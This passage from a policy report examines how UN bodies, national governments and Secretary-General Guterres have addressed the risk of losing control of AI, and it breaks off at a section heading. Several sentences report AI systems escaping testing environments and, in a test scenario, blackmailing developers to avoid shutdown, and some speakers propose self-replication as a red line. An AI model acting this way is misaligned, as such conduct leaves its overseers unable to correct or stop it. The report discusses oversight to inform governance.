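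She wanted AI that could do more with less data. A child, she pointed out, gains common sense by observing the world, without reading endless text from the internet. Systems that learned in a similar way would also adapt through interaction and recognise what they did not know. She wanted developers to rethink training data and tests from the start so that AI worked well in many languages and cultures. She also called on governments to pay for risky research, shared datasets and computers, and fellowships for researchers from countries that lacked them.

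Her proposals could make AI easier or harder to control. A system that recognises the limits of its knowledge should be easier to supervise, and more researchers might find safer designs. But if powerful AI became cheap enough for anyone to build, governments would have many more developers to watch, and the oversight that Bengio wanted would be harder to achieve. Neither briefer addressed this tension. Choi did ask how to measure "value alignment across societies", but she was asking whose values AI reflects, not whether anyone can control it.

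### The governments that named loss of control

The United States and Russia took opposite positions on existential risk, and China called for AI to remain under human control. Of the other 73 states, three clearly raised the possibility of AI itself escaping control, or of capabilities that could lead to this.

President Lee Jae Myung of the Republic of Korea recalled the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, which might grow up to devour its owner. He later asked what would happen "if this formidable tool were to escape human control", and answered that the future would be one of rampant disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. Those are mostly things that people do with AI, so even here he moved immediately from loss of control back to misuse.

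Belarus's foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, quoted his president, Alexander Lukashenko, as saying that AI able to teach itself "could doom humankind if it spirals out of control". Ryzhenkov was discussing weapons whose algorithms might begin to make their own decisions. He wanted states to agree on general mechanisms for controlling AI as soon as possible, but did not say what these would be. He also accused Western countries of trying to shut others out of AI, which would make a joint system of control hard to negotiate.

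Guatemala was the most specific. According to the United Nations transcript of 25 September, its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested that the Council consider red lines for AI development that threatens peace and security. His examples were "recursive self improvement, autonomous replication" and help in creating weapons of mass destruction. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself more capable, then uses that capability to improve itself again. Autonomous replication means that it copies itself to other computers without a person's help. Either could leave the operators unable to stop the system. An inspector could at least try to test for the things Martínez listed, unlike a general appeal for human control. Martínez also used the phrase "loss of control", but he was talking about weapons.

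Egypt's assistant foreign minister came close to raising the risk of losing control of AI. He said that artificial general intelligence, a future form of AI with abilities across many fields, would have knowledge exceeding human capacity. But he expected it to speed up science and human development, and asked only that people design and use it according to ethical standards.

Other speakers used language that might suggest the same concern, though they had something else in mind:

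| State | What it said | The danger it described |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Superintelligence is "on the horizon" | Chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, unintended escalation |
| Slovenia | AI is an existential threat as well as an opportunity | Errors and a lack of conscience in weapons, cyberattacks, over-reliance on AI |
| Australia | AI challenges the future of humanity | Its use in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems |
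| Ecuador | Frontier AI carries risks | Geopolitical competition and an arms race |
| Brazil | A software error could put millions of lives at risk | Faults in nuclear early warning or launch systems |
| Switzerland | AI can decide too quickly for humans to keep control | The use of force |

### Weapons, nuclear command and the development gap

More than 40 of the 76 states spoke about autonomous weapons or about keeping humans in charge of the decision to kill. For many of them this danger was already present, and a loss of control over AI that might happen in five or ten years was bound to seem remote by comparison. Malaysia and Brazil cited reports that Israel had used AI to select targets in Gaza. Ukraine said AI had already changed the war it was fighting, and Pakistan referred to autonomous munitions in its recent conflict with India.

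Losing control of an AI weapon and losing control of a civilian AI system are more alike than the speeches made them appear. The Red Cross's chief legal officer warned that AI makes it harder for the users of a weapon to understand, predict and control its effects. Such users wrongly believe they have control, and an AI developer might lose control of a civilian system in the same way. However, the Red Cross wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would not apply to that developer.

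At least ten states discussed AI's effect on nuclear command or deterrence. Indonesia called the integration of AI into nuclear command and control a real and looming threat and said this was not science fiction. Costa Rica wanted the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to discuss the matter at their next review conference. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that deterrence assumes the adversary is another human being, with inhibitions and an instinctive respect for life, and that it may stop working if states leave strategic decisions to AI.

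Developing countries often worried instead about being left without the technology. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people and 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". The Maldives said AI could help small islands make up for their shortage of teachers and doctors, and India insisted that nobody should restrict access to technology for development. A government with hardly any advanced AI has little reason to spend its few minutes at the Council on the danger of other countries' systems becoming too capable.

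Some delegations proposed a continuing role for the Council that could have covered loss of control. Slovenia asked for regular briefings by the Secretary-General on AI and security. Burundi wanted an international group of experts on AI's risks to peace. Singapore thought the Council might have to coordinate the response if an AI incident led states to misread one another's intentions. The Council adopted none of these ideas at the meeting, nor did it act on Guatemala's red lines there.

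## What has António Guterres warned of, and what has he asked for?

António Guterres became Secretary-General in 2017 and raised AI that year in his first speech at the opening of a General Assembly session. He said it could transform lives but might also have a dramatic effect on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". In Geneva in July 2026, he recalled that only two other leaders had mentioned AI (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). For most of the years between the two speeches, he warned mainly about what people might do with AI. He began to describe the growing independence of AI systems as a danger in the summer of 2026, and even then he seldom said outright that people might lose control of them.

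### The 2023 speech and the idea of an agency

In June 2023 Guterres told reporters that he favoured an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear sites. He took a looser version of the idea to the Security Council on 18 July. *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023) puts misuse first. He said that terrorists, criminals or governments using AI maliciously could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", then warned of cyberattacks, disinformation and deepfakes.

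He also spoke briefly about harm that nobody intends. Companies designed social media to connect people, he said, but others now use it to undermine elections. In one sentence, he called malfunctioning AI systems a "huge area of concern", without saying what a malfunction might look like. He attributed the warning about existential risk to AI's creators, several of whom had signed the statement on extinction two months earlier. He said that ignoring such risks would be a dereliction of duty to future generations, but he did not explain how AI might cause a catastrophe.

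Guterres offered three models for the new UN body: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews scientific research but cannot tell anyone what to do. He did not choose between them, though he wanted the new body to administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance", which is more than the climate panel does.

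The same speech also gives good reasons against the nuclear model. Guterres pointed out that powerful AI models were already available to the public, that private companies led the field, and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". An inspector can check whether uranium is missing from a store, but nothing goes missing when someone copies an AI model. Inspectors might find it easier to monitor the large data centres that developers need, but Guterres did not discuss these.

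His other requests mostly concerned weapons and the use of force. He wanted a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war. He also wanted governments to agree that human control over nuclear weapons "should never be withdrawn", to develop rules for military AI, and to regulate the use of AI in counter-terrorism. The weapons treaty was the only one of these with a deadline.

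### What he meant by "out of control" in 2025

In January 2025 Guterres warned the General Assembly about "out-of-control technology", according to a news story reposted on group.lt. He listed it with wars, inequality and climate change as ills that could threaten humanity's existence. He probably meant technology that governments were failing to regulate, rather than AI escaping human control, because he described the other ills in similar terms, calling conflicts "runaway" and inequalities "rampant". He told the World Economic Forum that month that the unlimited expansion of AI could be an existential threat, which fits this reading.

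Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Morung Express' *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI* quotes his next sentence, which was about life-and-death decisions, and he then turned to military AI. Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* reports that he set four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, trustworthy information, and help for poorer countries. The dangers he described were AI-enabled targeting, cyberattacks and deepfakes. Yoshua Bengio warned the same meeting that humans might irreversibly lose control of AI, but the reports of Guterres's speech contain no similar warning.

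In January 2026 Guterres said that humanity must steer technology. *UN chief warns of a world in chaos* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that he was worried then that a handful of companies might control the algorithms that shape public life. That is a real problem, but it concerns which people control the algorithms rather than the risk of humans losing control of AI.

### "Machines that decide"

Guterres's language changed when the Scientific Panel produced its first report. The Panel warned that a catastrophe could come from AI acting "on its own" as well as from people who misuse it, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a timeline from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when he introduced the report in New York on 1 July 2026. But he drew a political lesson in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent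 Scientific Panel* (2026), warning that unless countries agreed on common rules, governments and the public would lose influence over the results as AI progressed.

Guterres went further when he opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva a few days later. He said AI systems were "no longer tools awaiting instruction" but were writing code, acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight. The world's institutions, he said, were "not ready for machines that decide". He also warned that some lines cannot be uncrossed. He discussed autonomous weapons separately, near the end of the speech.

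By July 2026, Guterres was treating the independence of AI systems as a danger separate from misuse and weapons. This was not quite a warning about loss of control, because an AI agent may make thousands of unsupervised choices with the approval of an owner who can still switch it off. He did not say what would happen if the owner could not switch it off.

In Geneva, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Both could help governments spot a system that its makers cannot control. He also called for "red lines" about human rights and about keeping people responsible for decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. Guatemala had suggested a different kind to the Council in 2025, listing AI that improves or copies itself.

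Much of the speech was about other problems. He proposed a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can access and connect children in distress to human help. He promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI that would give poorer countries skills, data and computing power. He also asked AI companies to publish their environmental footprint.

### Runaway AI, September 2026

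Several events that September made loss of control much harder for the UN to ignore. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On 12 September the company's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers should take the time to put adequate safeguards in place. Leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed.

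Four days later, Guterres told reporters that the world faced three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He spent nearly half his remarks on AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He had opened the equivalent press conference on 18 September 2025 with a list of the world's troubles that included "new technologies racing ahead without guardrails" but did not name AI, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's Press Conference*.

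*Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he named loss of control. But that is Sputnik's wording, and the UN's own news story uses "runaway". His clearest recognition of loss of control therefore depends heavily on what he meant by that ambiguous word. He had used it for conflicts in 2025 and for the speed of AI's progress in Geneva. He probably meant more by it this time, because the news was full of models escaping from tests. But he is also reported as saying that AI was developing faster than people's understanding of its risks, which is again about speed.

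Guterres raised a new concern that a voluntary pause in AI development would not work if only a few countries joined it. He said the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". In 2023 he had told the Council that the world needed "a race to develop AI for good".

Guterres again called runaway AI an existential threat on 22 September, when he opened the Assembly's general debate for the last time, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) gives the fullest account of his remarks on AI. He compared the problem to the Cold War, when nuclear rivals set up ways to avoid misunderstandings and manage escalation. He wanted the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks and cooperate on testing. He also asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development and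 a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. The similarity to Amodei's title is striking, but it does not prove that Guterres took the idea from the essay.

Guterres told the Assembly, "The danger is technology without accountability." That would be a good diagnosis if AI companies knew how to build safe systems and were cutting corners. But if Bengio is right that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced system reliably follow instructions, a company could be fully accountable and still lose control. Sharing information and testing systems together would help more with that problem than accountability would.

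At the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres again asked for common baselines for frontier AI, but he did not include loss of control among the dangers he listed. Global Issues reports that he told members they had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace. His warnings seem to depend on the forum as well as the date, and he has mostly talked to the Council about war.

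### Volker Türk's more explicit warning

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, spoke earlier and more plainly than Guterres. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 member states, that he agreed with industry insiders who saw advanced AI as a possible "existential risk to humanity". According to the machine transcript, *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), he said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". Anthropic had reported this kind of blackmail in 2025, in a fictional scenario it wrote as a test. In the speeches above, Guterres never described an AI system resisting its operators.

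Türk called for "cast iron guarantees" of AI's safety. Nobody could give such guarantees, so taken literally, his demand would require developers to stop work on the most advanced systems until someone could, though he did not draw that conclusion. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that, at a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to agree on international red lines. He also wanted independent verification.

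A week later he sent an open letter to governments and AI developers, warning that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He welcomed Amodei's essay but called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". He wrote that countries with leading AI companies should make those companies report serious incidents and check how their products affect human rights, and that governments should also verify what the systems can do. He said companies in China and the United States were at the forefront and asked countries to align their approaches.

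Guterres appealed to governments in general, with extra responsibility for the most advanced ones, and most of what he wanted required them to negotiate with each other. Much of Türk's list could start with a national law in the United States or China. Türk also thought governments should judge AI's risks mainly by their effect on human rights. This lets him treat extinction, surveillance and job losses as one subject, since they all affect people's rights, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which to deal with first.

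### What became of the requests

| What Guterres asked for or supported | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A new UN agency or similar body for AI | Governments had not created one, and his own Advisory Body did not recommend an agency |
| An advisory body on AI | He set it up himself in October 2023, and it finished its report in September 2024 |
| A scientific panel | The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it published its first report in July 2026 |
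| A global dialogue | The Assembly created it by the same resolution, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026 |
| A treaty banning certain autonomous weapons by 2026 | A push by about 100 countries to start negotiations fell short in November 2026 |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | States had no binding agreement, and he was still asking for one |
| Common baselines and a risk framework for advanced AI | Both remained proposals |

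Guterres got the bodies he requested to study and discuss AI, but not the measures that would stop a government or company from doing something it wanted to do.

This roughly matches the powers of his office. The Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer and allows him to bring any threat to peace to the Security Council's attention. He has no vote there or in the Assembly, and cannot give orders to a state or a company. In July 2023 he could announce that he was convening an advisory board, but for the rest of his programme he could only tell the Council, "I hope Member States will debate these options". The Panel and the Dialogue needed the Assembly's agreement, and a weapons treaty needs states willing to negotiate and join it.

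Guterres's influence also depends on whether powerful governments want to work through the UN. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) describes him as trying to make the UN a forum for governing new technology while major powers increasingly bypassed it. On the day of Guterres's last Assembly speech, President Donald Trump told the Assembly that whoever wins at AI "wins".

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026 (News.at, *UNO*, 2026), only three months after he proposed the risk framework. Türk will stay longer, because he won a new four-year term in July despite opposition from Russia and the United States (The Nightly, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*). His office cannot bind governments either.

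## What did the High-level Advisory Body recommend, and why not an AI agency?

In October 2023 António Guterres, who had already spoken in favour of a UN agency for AI, set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, to advise on international oversight of the technology. Eleven months later the body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and five other measures, none of which would let the UN give orders to a company or a government. It decided not to recommend an agency for the time being, but listed the prospect of uncontrollable AI among the developments that could justify one.

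### The members and how they worked

The Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN, and they served in a personal capacity. Guterres chose them from candidates whom governments had nominated or who had answered a public call. The UN reports more than 2,000 nominations, while draft slides on the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* give more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures could be right, since a candidate can receive more than one nomination.

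The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when the work began, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Mira Murati of OpenAI and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. Zeng Yi, who had warned the Security Council about extinction that July, was also a member, as was Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI.

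Companies that an AI agency might have inspected therefore had people on the body that decided whether to propose one. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but the published text does not show whether they influenced the decision. The members call their final report a "majority consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail, and they do not record who disagreed about what.

The body met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. For the final report it also held 18 "deep dives", specialist discussions with more than 500 experts in all, and received over 250 written submissions. The discussions covered subjects such as education, farming, gender and health, and three were on peace and security. None was mainly about loss of control.

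### How the wording on loss of control changed

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023), sorted risks mainly by their cause. Some came from technical limits, such as bias and invented answers, some from people using AI to do harm, and some from the way people and machines interact, for example when people trust a system too much. The last group, "larger safety issues", included autonomous weapons and "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI". The members wrote that such AI might threaten humanity's existence, but noted a debate over whether and how anyone could assess the threat.

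In its discussion of emergencies, the Advisory Body wrote that the possibility of "rogue AI escaping control" "cannot be ruled out", and gave this as one reason the world needed a shared capacity to monitor and respond to AI incidents. Its list of possible international functions included "off-switches".

Neither passage is in the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which appeared the following September. It classifies risks by who or what could suffer the harm, an approach that the interim report had already tried alongside the list of causes:

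- Individuals, who may face manipulation, surveillance, unfair trials or lost jobs.
- Politics and society, where the examples include disinformation, discrimination and autonomous weapons.
- The economy, including concentrated power and dependence on other people's technology.
- The environment, through heavy use of energy, water and minerals.

The list does not include a system escaping its operators. The nearest entry, "loss of human autonomy", is listed under individuals and is about people's freedom to make their own choices.

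The members argued that this scheme directs attention to who is at risk and who should be held responsible. It works well for children, their main example, because a government can ask what children need and require companies to provide it. But everyone could be a victim of loss of control, so identifying who is vulnerable doesn't help a regulator much. The regulator needs to know which systems could escape and under what conditions.

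Loss of control comes up elsewhere in the final report. The members wrote that nobody understands AI well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", and suggested in a footnote that governments might one day debate a ban on developing uncontrollable systems. They took the risk seriously in both reports, but in the interim report they treated it as a reason to start building emergency capacity, and in the final report as something that might happen later and change their assessment. They explained that they had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks, and did not know whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely.

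The Advisory Body was much firmer about weapons. It said AI should not decide to kill, and urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

### What the experts in its survey feared

At the body's request, the office of Guterres's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. It asked whether AI development and adoption would speed up, how worried the experts were about harm overall, and whether they had recently become more worried. They also rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm on a five-point scale and could add comments. Of the experts, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months.

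Unintended autonomous action, for which the survey gave "loss of human control over autonomous agents" as an example, came 13th of the 14:

| Kind of harm | Share concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Deliberate use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
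| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, excluding weapons | 42% |
| Unintended interactions between AI systems | 38% |

This is good evidence that experts in 2024 thought other problems were more pressing, but weaker evidence of how dangerous they thought loss of control was. The survey asked only about the period up to late 2025, so someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2030 could honestly have ticked "not concerned". The sample was also not random. The envoy's office started with its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, then asked for referrals to reach regions with few respondents.

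More surprisingly, Western experts gave unintended autonomous action an average of 2.95 out of 5, the lowest score for any of the 14 harms, while experts from the rest of the world gave it 3.28. The gap was modest but one of the largest in the survey, and it counts against the idea that loss of control is mainly a Western worry.

A newer survey looked beyond the next 18 months. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that these experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk to have more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe on current trends. The two surveys can't show that opinion changed between 2024 and 2026, because they asked different questions, and the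 answer can depend greatly on whether experts are asked about the next 18 months or about the worst that might happen.

### The seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body began its case for UN action with the question of who was being left out. It looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the declarations from the AI summits in Britain and South Korea. Seven countries, all of them rich democracies, had joined every one, and 118 countries had joined none. This helps to explain why three of its seven recommendations are about sharing AI's benefits:

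1. An independent scientific panel would report every year on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain. It would also issue special reports when new risks emerged.
2. Governments, companies and others would meet twice a year to compare policies. They could also share information, voluntarily, about AI incidents that had overwhelmed national agencies.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for testing AI systems, and identify gaps. Terms such as "safety" and "fairness" had no agreed meaning among the organisations that set standards.
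4. A network of training centres would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. A global fund would help countries that could not otherwise afford computing power, data or AI models. The body put the need at between $350 million and $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
6. A data framework would set out common principles for the data that developers use to train AI, including where it comes from and who may use it.
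7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

Of the recommendations, the panel and the dialogue bear most directly on loss of control. The panel could tell governments that a system was becoming harder to control, and the dialogue would give them somewhere to discuss it.

### Why it held back from an agency

The body's terms of reference had invited it to make detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timetable of a new agency. It concluded from its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Responses to the interim report pointed out that states would have to accept obligations in a treaty before an agency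 could enforce them.

These are good reasons to think that an agency could not have been created in 2024, but they do not show that the world doesn't need one. The report's comparison with existing institutions is more useful on that question.

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency, states accept inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A state that breaks its commitments may face action by the Security Council. The advisory body thought AI a poor fit for this model. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials and facilities, many of them under government control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The most powerful AI has a huge range of uses, and companies as well as states have it. The advisory body also expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

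This is convincing for AI in general, but less so for the systems most likely to escape control. In another footnote, the body observed that a given AI system gets cheaper over time, but the most advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive. Such expensive systems depend on large data centres, which inspectors could find. The body's evidence is therefore compatible with an agency that monitors only the largest projects, an option it did not examine separately.

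In civil aviation, governments and industry agree safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, and countries can keep out aircraft that fail to meet them. This is why a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit. The body liked the result but pointed out that aircraft technology is well established and civilian aircraft are easy to tell apart from military ones. Neither is true of general-purpose AI. Loss of control adds another difficulty because regulators know what a safe aircraft looks like but, if Yoshua Bengio is right, nobody has a proven design for safe advanced AI.

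The body took more from climate science. It credited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with giving governments a shared body of knowledge, which made it easier for them to cooperate, and it wanted something similar for AI. Governments can accept such a panel without giving up any power, so it is the easiest of these models to copy. But such a panel does not guarantee action. The body itself remarked that the world was late to realise that climate change needed a collective response.

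The advisory body also found ideas in finance and physics. The Financial Action Task Force, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no founding treaty. It relies on countries reviewing one another and on the damage to a country's reputation if that country fails a review. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money, talent and equipment, though the body thought AI research needed to be more spread out.

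The body gave only a few lines to perhaps the closest precedent for loss of control, the limits scientists set on gene-splicing experiments in 1975, and did not develop the comparison. Those limits required stronger containment for experiments with a higher estimated risk, and effectively ruled out some experiments because nobody could guarantee containment. Applied to AI, the same rule would require developers to show that they could contain a system before they built it.

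### What would change its mind

The UN AI Advisory Body said that a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. It gave three possible thresholds:

- Developers might be about to build AI that nobody could control or contain.
- Someone might put AI systems into use that nobody could trace back to a responsible person, company or state.
- AI might show signs of superintelligence, which the body said was not present in the systems of 2024.

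An agency could then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states were meeting their obligations and coordinate emergency responses.

The body itself raised the objection that by then it could be too late. In response, it proposed that experts keep watch through the scientific panel and that governments share news of incidents through the dialogue. But its interim report had estimated that international enforcement, emergency response and monitoring would each take more than three years to set up. If governments wait for a threshold before they start, they need at least that much warning to act in time.

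The body also did not say who would decide that AI had crossed a threshold. It left any decision to begin a formal process to governments. Mozambique also did not say who would make that judgment about AI in its conditional treaty proposal of 2023.

After AI systems escaped from testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, one government could reasonably have argued that uncontrollable AI was now in prospect, and another could have answered that people had managed to stop the incidents. The scientific panel that the Advisory Body had asked for could inform that argument but had no authority to settle it. In its preliminary report that July, the panel repeated the Advisory Body's worry that by the time the evidence was conclusive, it might be too late to respond, according to TradeArabia.

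### Too little or too much?

Some critics wanted the UN to go further. *Responsible AI Governance*, a response to the interim report, called for legally binding norms in place of voluntary measures and self-regulation. Some of the organisations the body consulted asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The body had written in its interim report that self-regulation was not enough and that governments would have to enforce binding norms, but neither of its reports proposed a treaty.

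The body had some justification, since negotiators would have struggled in 2024 to write a general rule against uncontrollable AI without an agreed way to test for it. That does not excuse its weak proposal on incidents. A duty to report serious incidents would have needed only a list of what counts and someone to receive the reports, without new science or inspectors. The body instead proposed voluntary sharing, and only for incidents that had stretched or exceeded a state's capacity to respond. If a company lost control of a system for a day and then recovered it, the incident could fall outside the scheme.

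Others doubted that the UN needed new institutions. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* asked whether the UN should instead rely on its existing bodies to adapt rules that already bind states and companies. One argument for this is that the Advisory Body found 27 UN-related agreements and other documents that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, whereas none of the 29 UN documents written specifically about AI was binding.

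The binding agreements cover matters such as human rights, labour, trade and biological weapons, and the body pointed out that no UN organisation has a mandate covering AI as a whole. If an AI system escaped from a company in one country and copied itself to computers in another, it isn't obvious which UN organisation would be responsible. An AI office would at least give governments a point of contact, though the body wanted it to concentrate on civilian uses and gave it no power to intervene.

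The governments that had little interest in an agency largely got what they wanted. World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact three days after the final report came out, and the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* credits the recommendations with inspiring them. Given the short gap, most of that influence probably came from the interim report and the consultations. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in 2025.

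| Recommendation | Carried out by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Yes. Its 40 members are within the range of 30 to 50 that the body suggested |
| Policy dialogue | Yes, but once a year instead of twice |
| Standards exchange | Partly. International standards organisations launched a shared database of AI standards in 2025 |
| Capacity development network | Unclear. The Assembly had backed AI capacity-building in general in July 2024, before the final report |
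| Global fund | Not by July 2026, when Guterres was still promising recommendations for one |
| Data framework | Partly at most. The Compact provided for a UN working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | Partly. The UN opened an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025, with a remit wider than AI |

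## What has the General Assembly agreed on AI risk, and by what votes?

The General Assembly adopted four main texts on civilian AI between March 2024 and August 2025, all without a vote. None names loss of control, extinction or catastrophe as a risk of AI. The United States supported the first three and let the fourth pass. Six months later, it forced a vote on who should sit on the Scientific Panel, and almost every state that took part voted against the United States.

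| Text | Who led or tabled it | How it describes risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | Harm from "improper or malicious" AI, with a list of examples |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | "Potential risks and challenges" |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Negotiated by the whole membership | Risks in general, for a scientific panel to assess |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | President of the General Assembly | "Opportunities, risks and impacts" |

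### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The draft of the American resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), listed 55 sponsors, including Britain, France, Brazil and South Africa, but not China, Russia or India. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that more than 120 states besides the United States had backed the resolution by the day it was adopted.

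The American representative who introduced the resolution said the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, she also spoke of AI's existential challenges, but the danger she then described was AI-generated content in elections.

The resolution attributes risk to the "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI, for example without adequate safeguards or in breach of international law. According to the resolution, this could slow progress on development, widen gaps between countries, undermine reliable information, lead to discrimination and human rights violations, and increase the risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

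The word "accidents" comes closest to describing loss of control. "Improper design" might also cover it, if releasing a system that nobody knows how to control counts as improper. But the phrase fits a careless company better than one that follows the best available methods and still loses control.

Some of the practical recommendations would help with loss of control, even though the Assembly did not have it in mind. The Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing before release, to let users and outsiders report incidents, and to share information about the risks of "advanced" systems. Human oversight in this text mostly means reviewing automated decisions and offering redress to the people they affect, such as someone refused a loan by a computer. That would do little to help an engineer stop an AI agent.

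The resolution's strongest sentence calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. This could be read to cover a system beyond anyone's control, but that reading would be strained. The resolution is also only a recommendation.

China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American text as more general and his own as focused on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI.

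The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) repeats the words "improper or malicious" but replaces the American text's list of harms with the phrase "potential risks and challenges" and drops its reference to accidents. The resolution expresses concern that developing countries are falling further behind, and calls poverty the greatest global challenge for sustainable development.

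It also expresses concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder AI's development, and calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Both passages are probably aimed at American restrictions on technology and investment. Fu thanked the United States for its role in the negotiations but criticised a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese AI. China therefore saw other governments' limits on access to the technology as one of the dangers. A government worried about loss of control might want some of those limits, at least on the most capable systems.

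### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia had proposed an amendment on UN intervention in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction, which concerned sovereignty in general and had little to do with AI. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the whole package without a vote.

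The Compact is vague about what might go wrong with AI. Its main contribution was a commitment to create the Panel and the Dialogue, and it left their membership and powers to be negotiated later. The president of the Assembly chose the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to run the negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

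### How the Panel's task shrank

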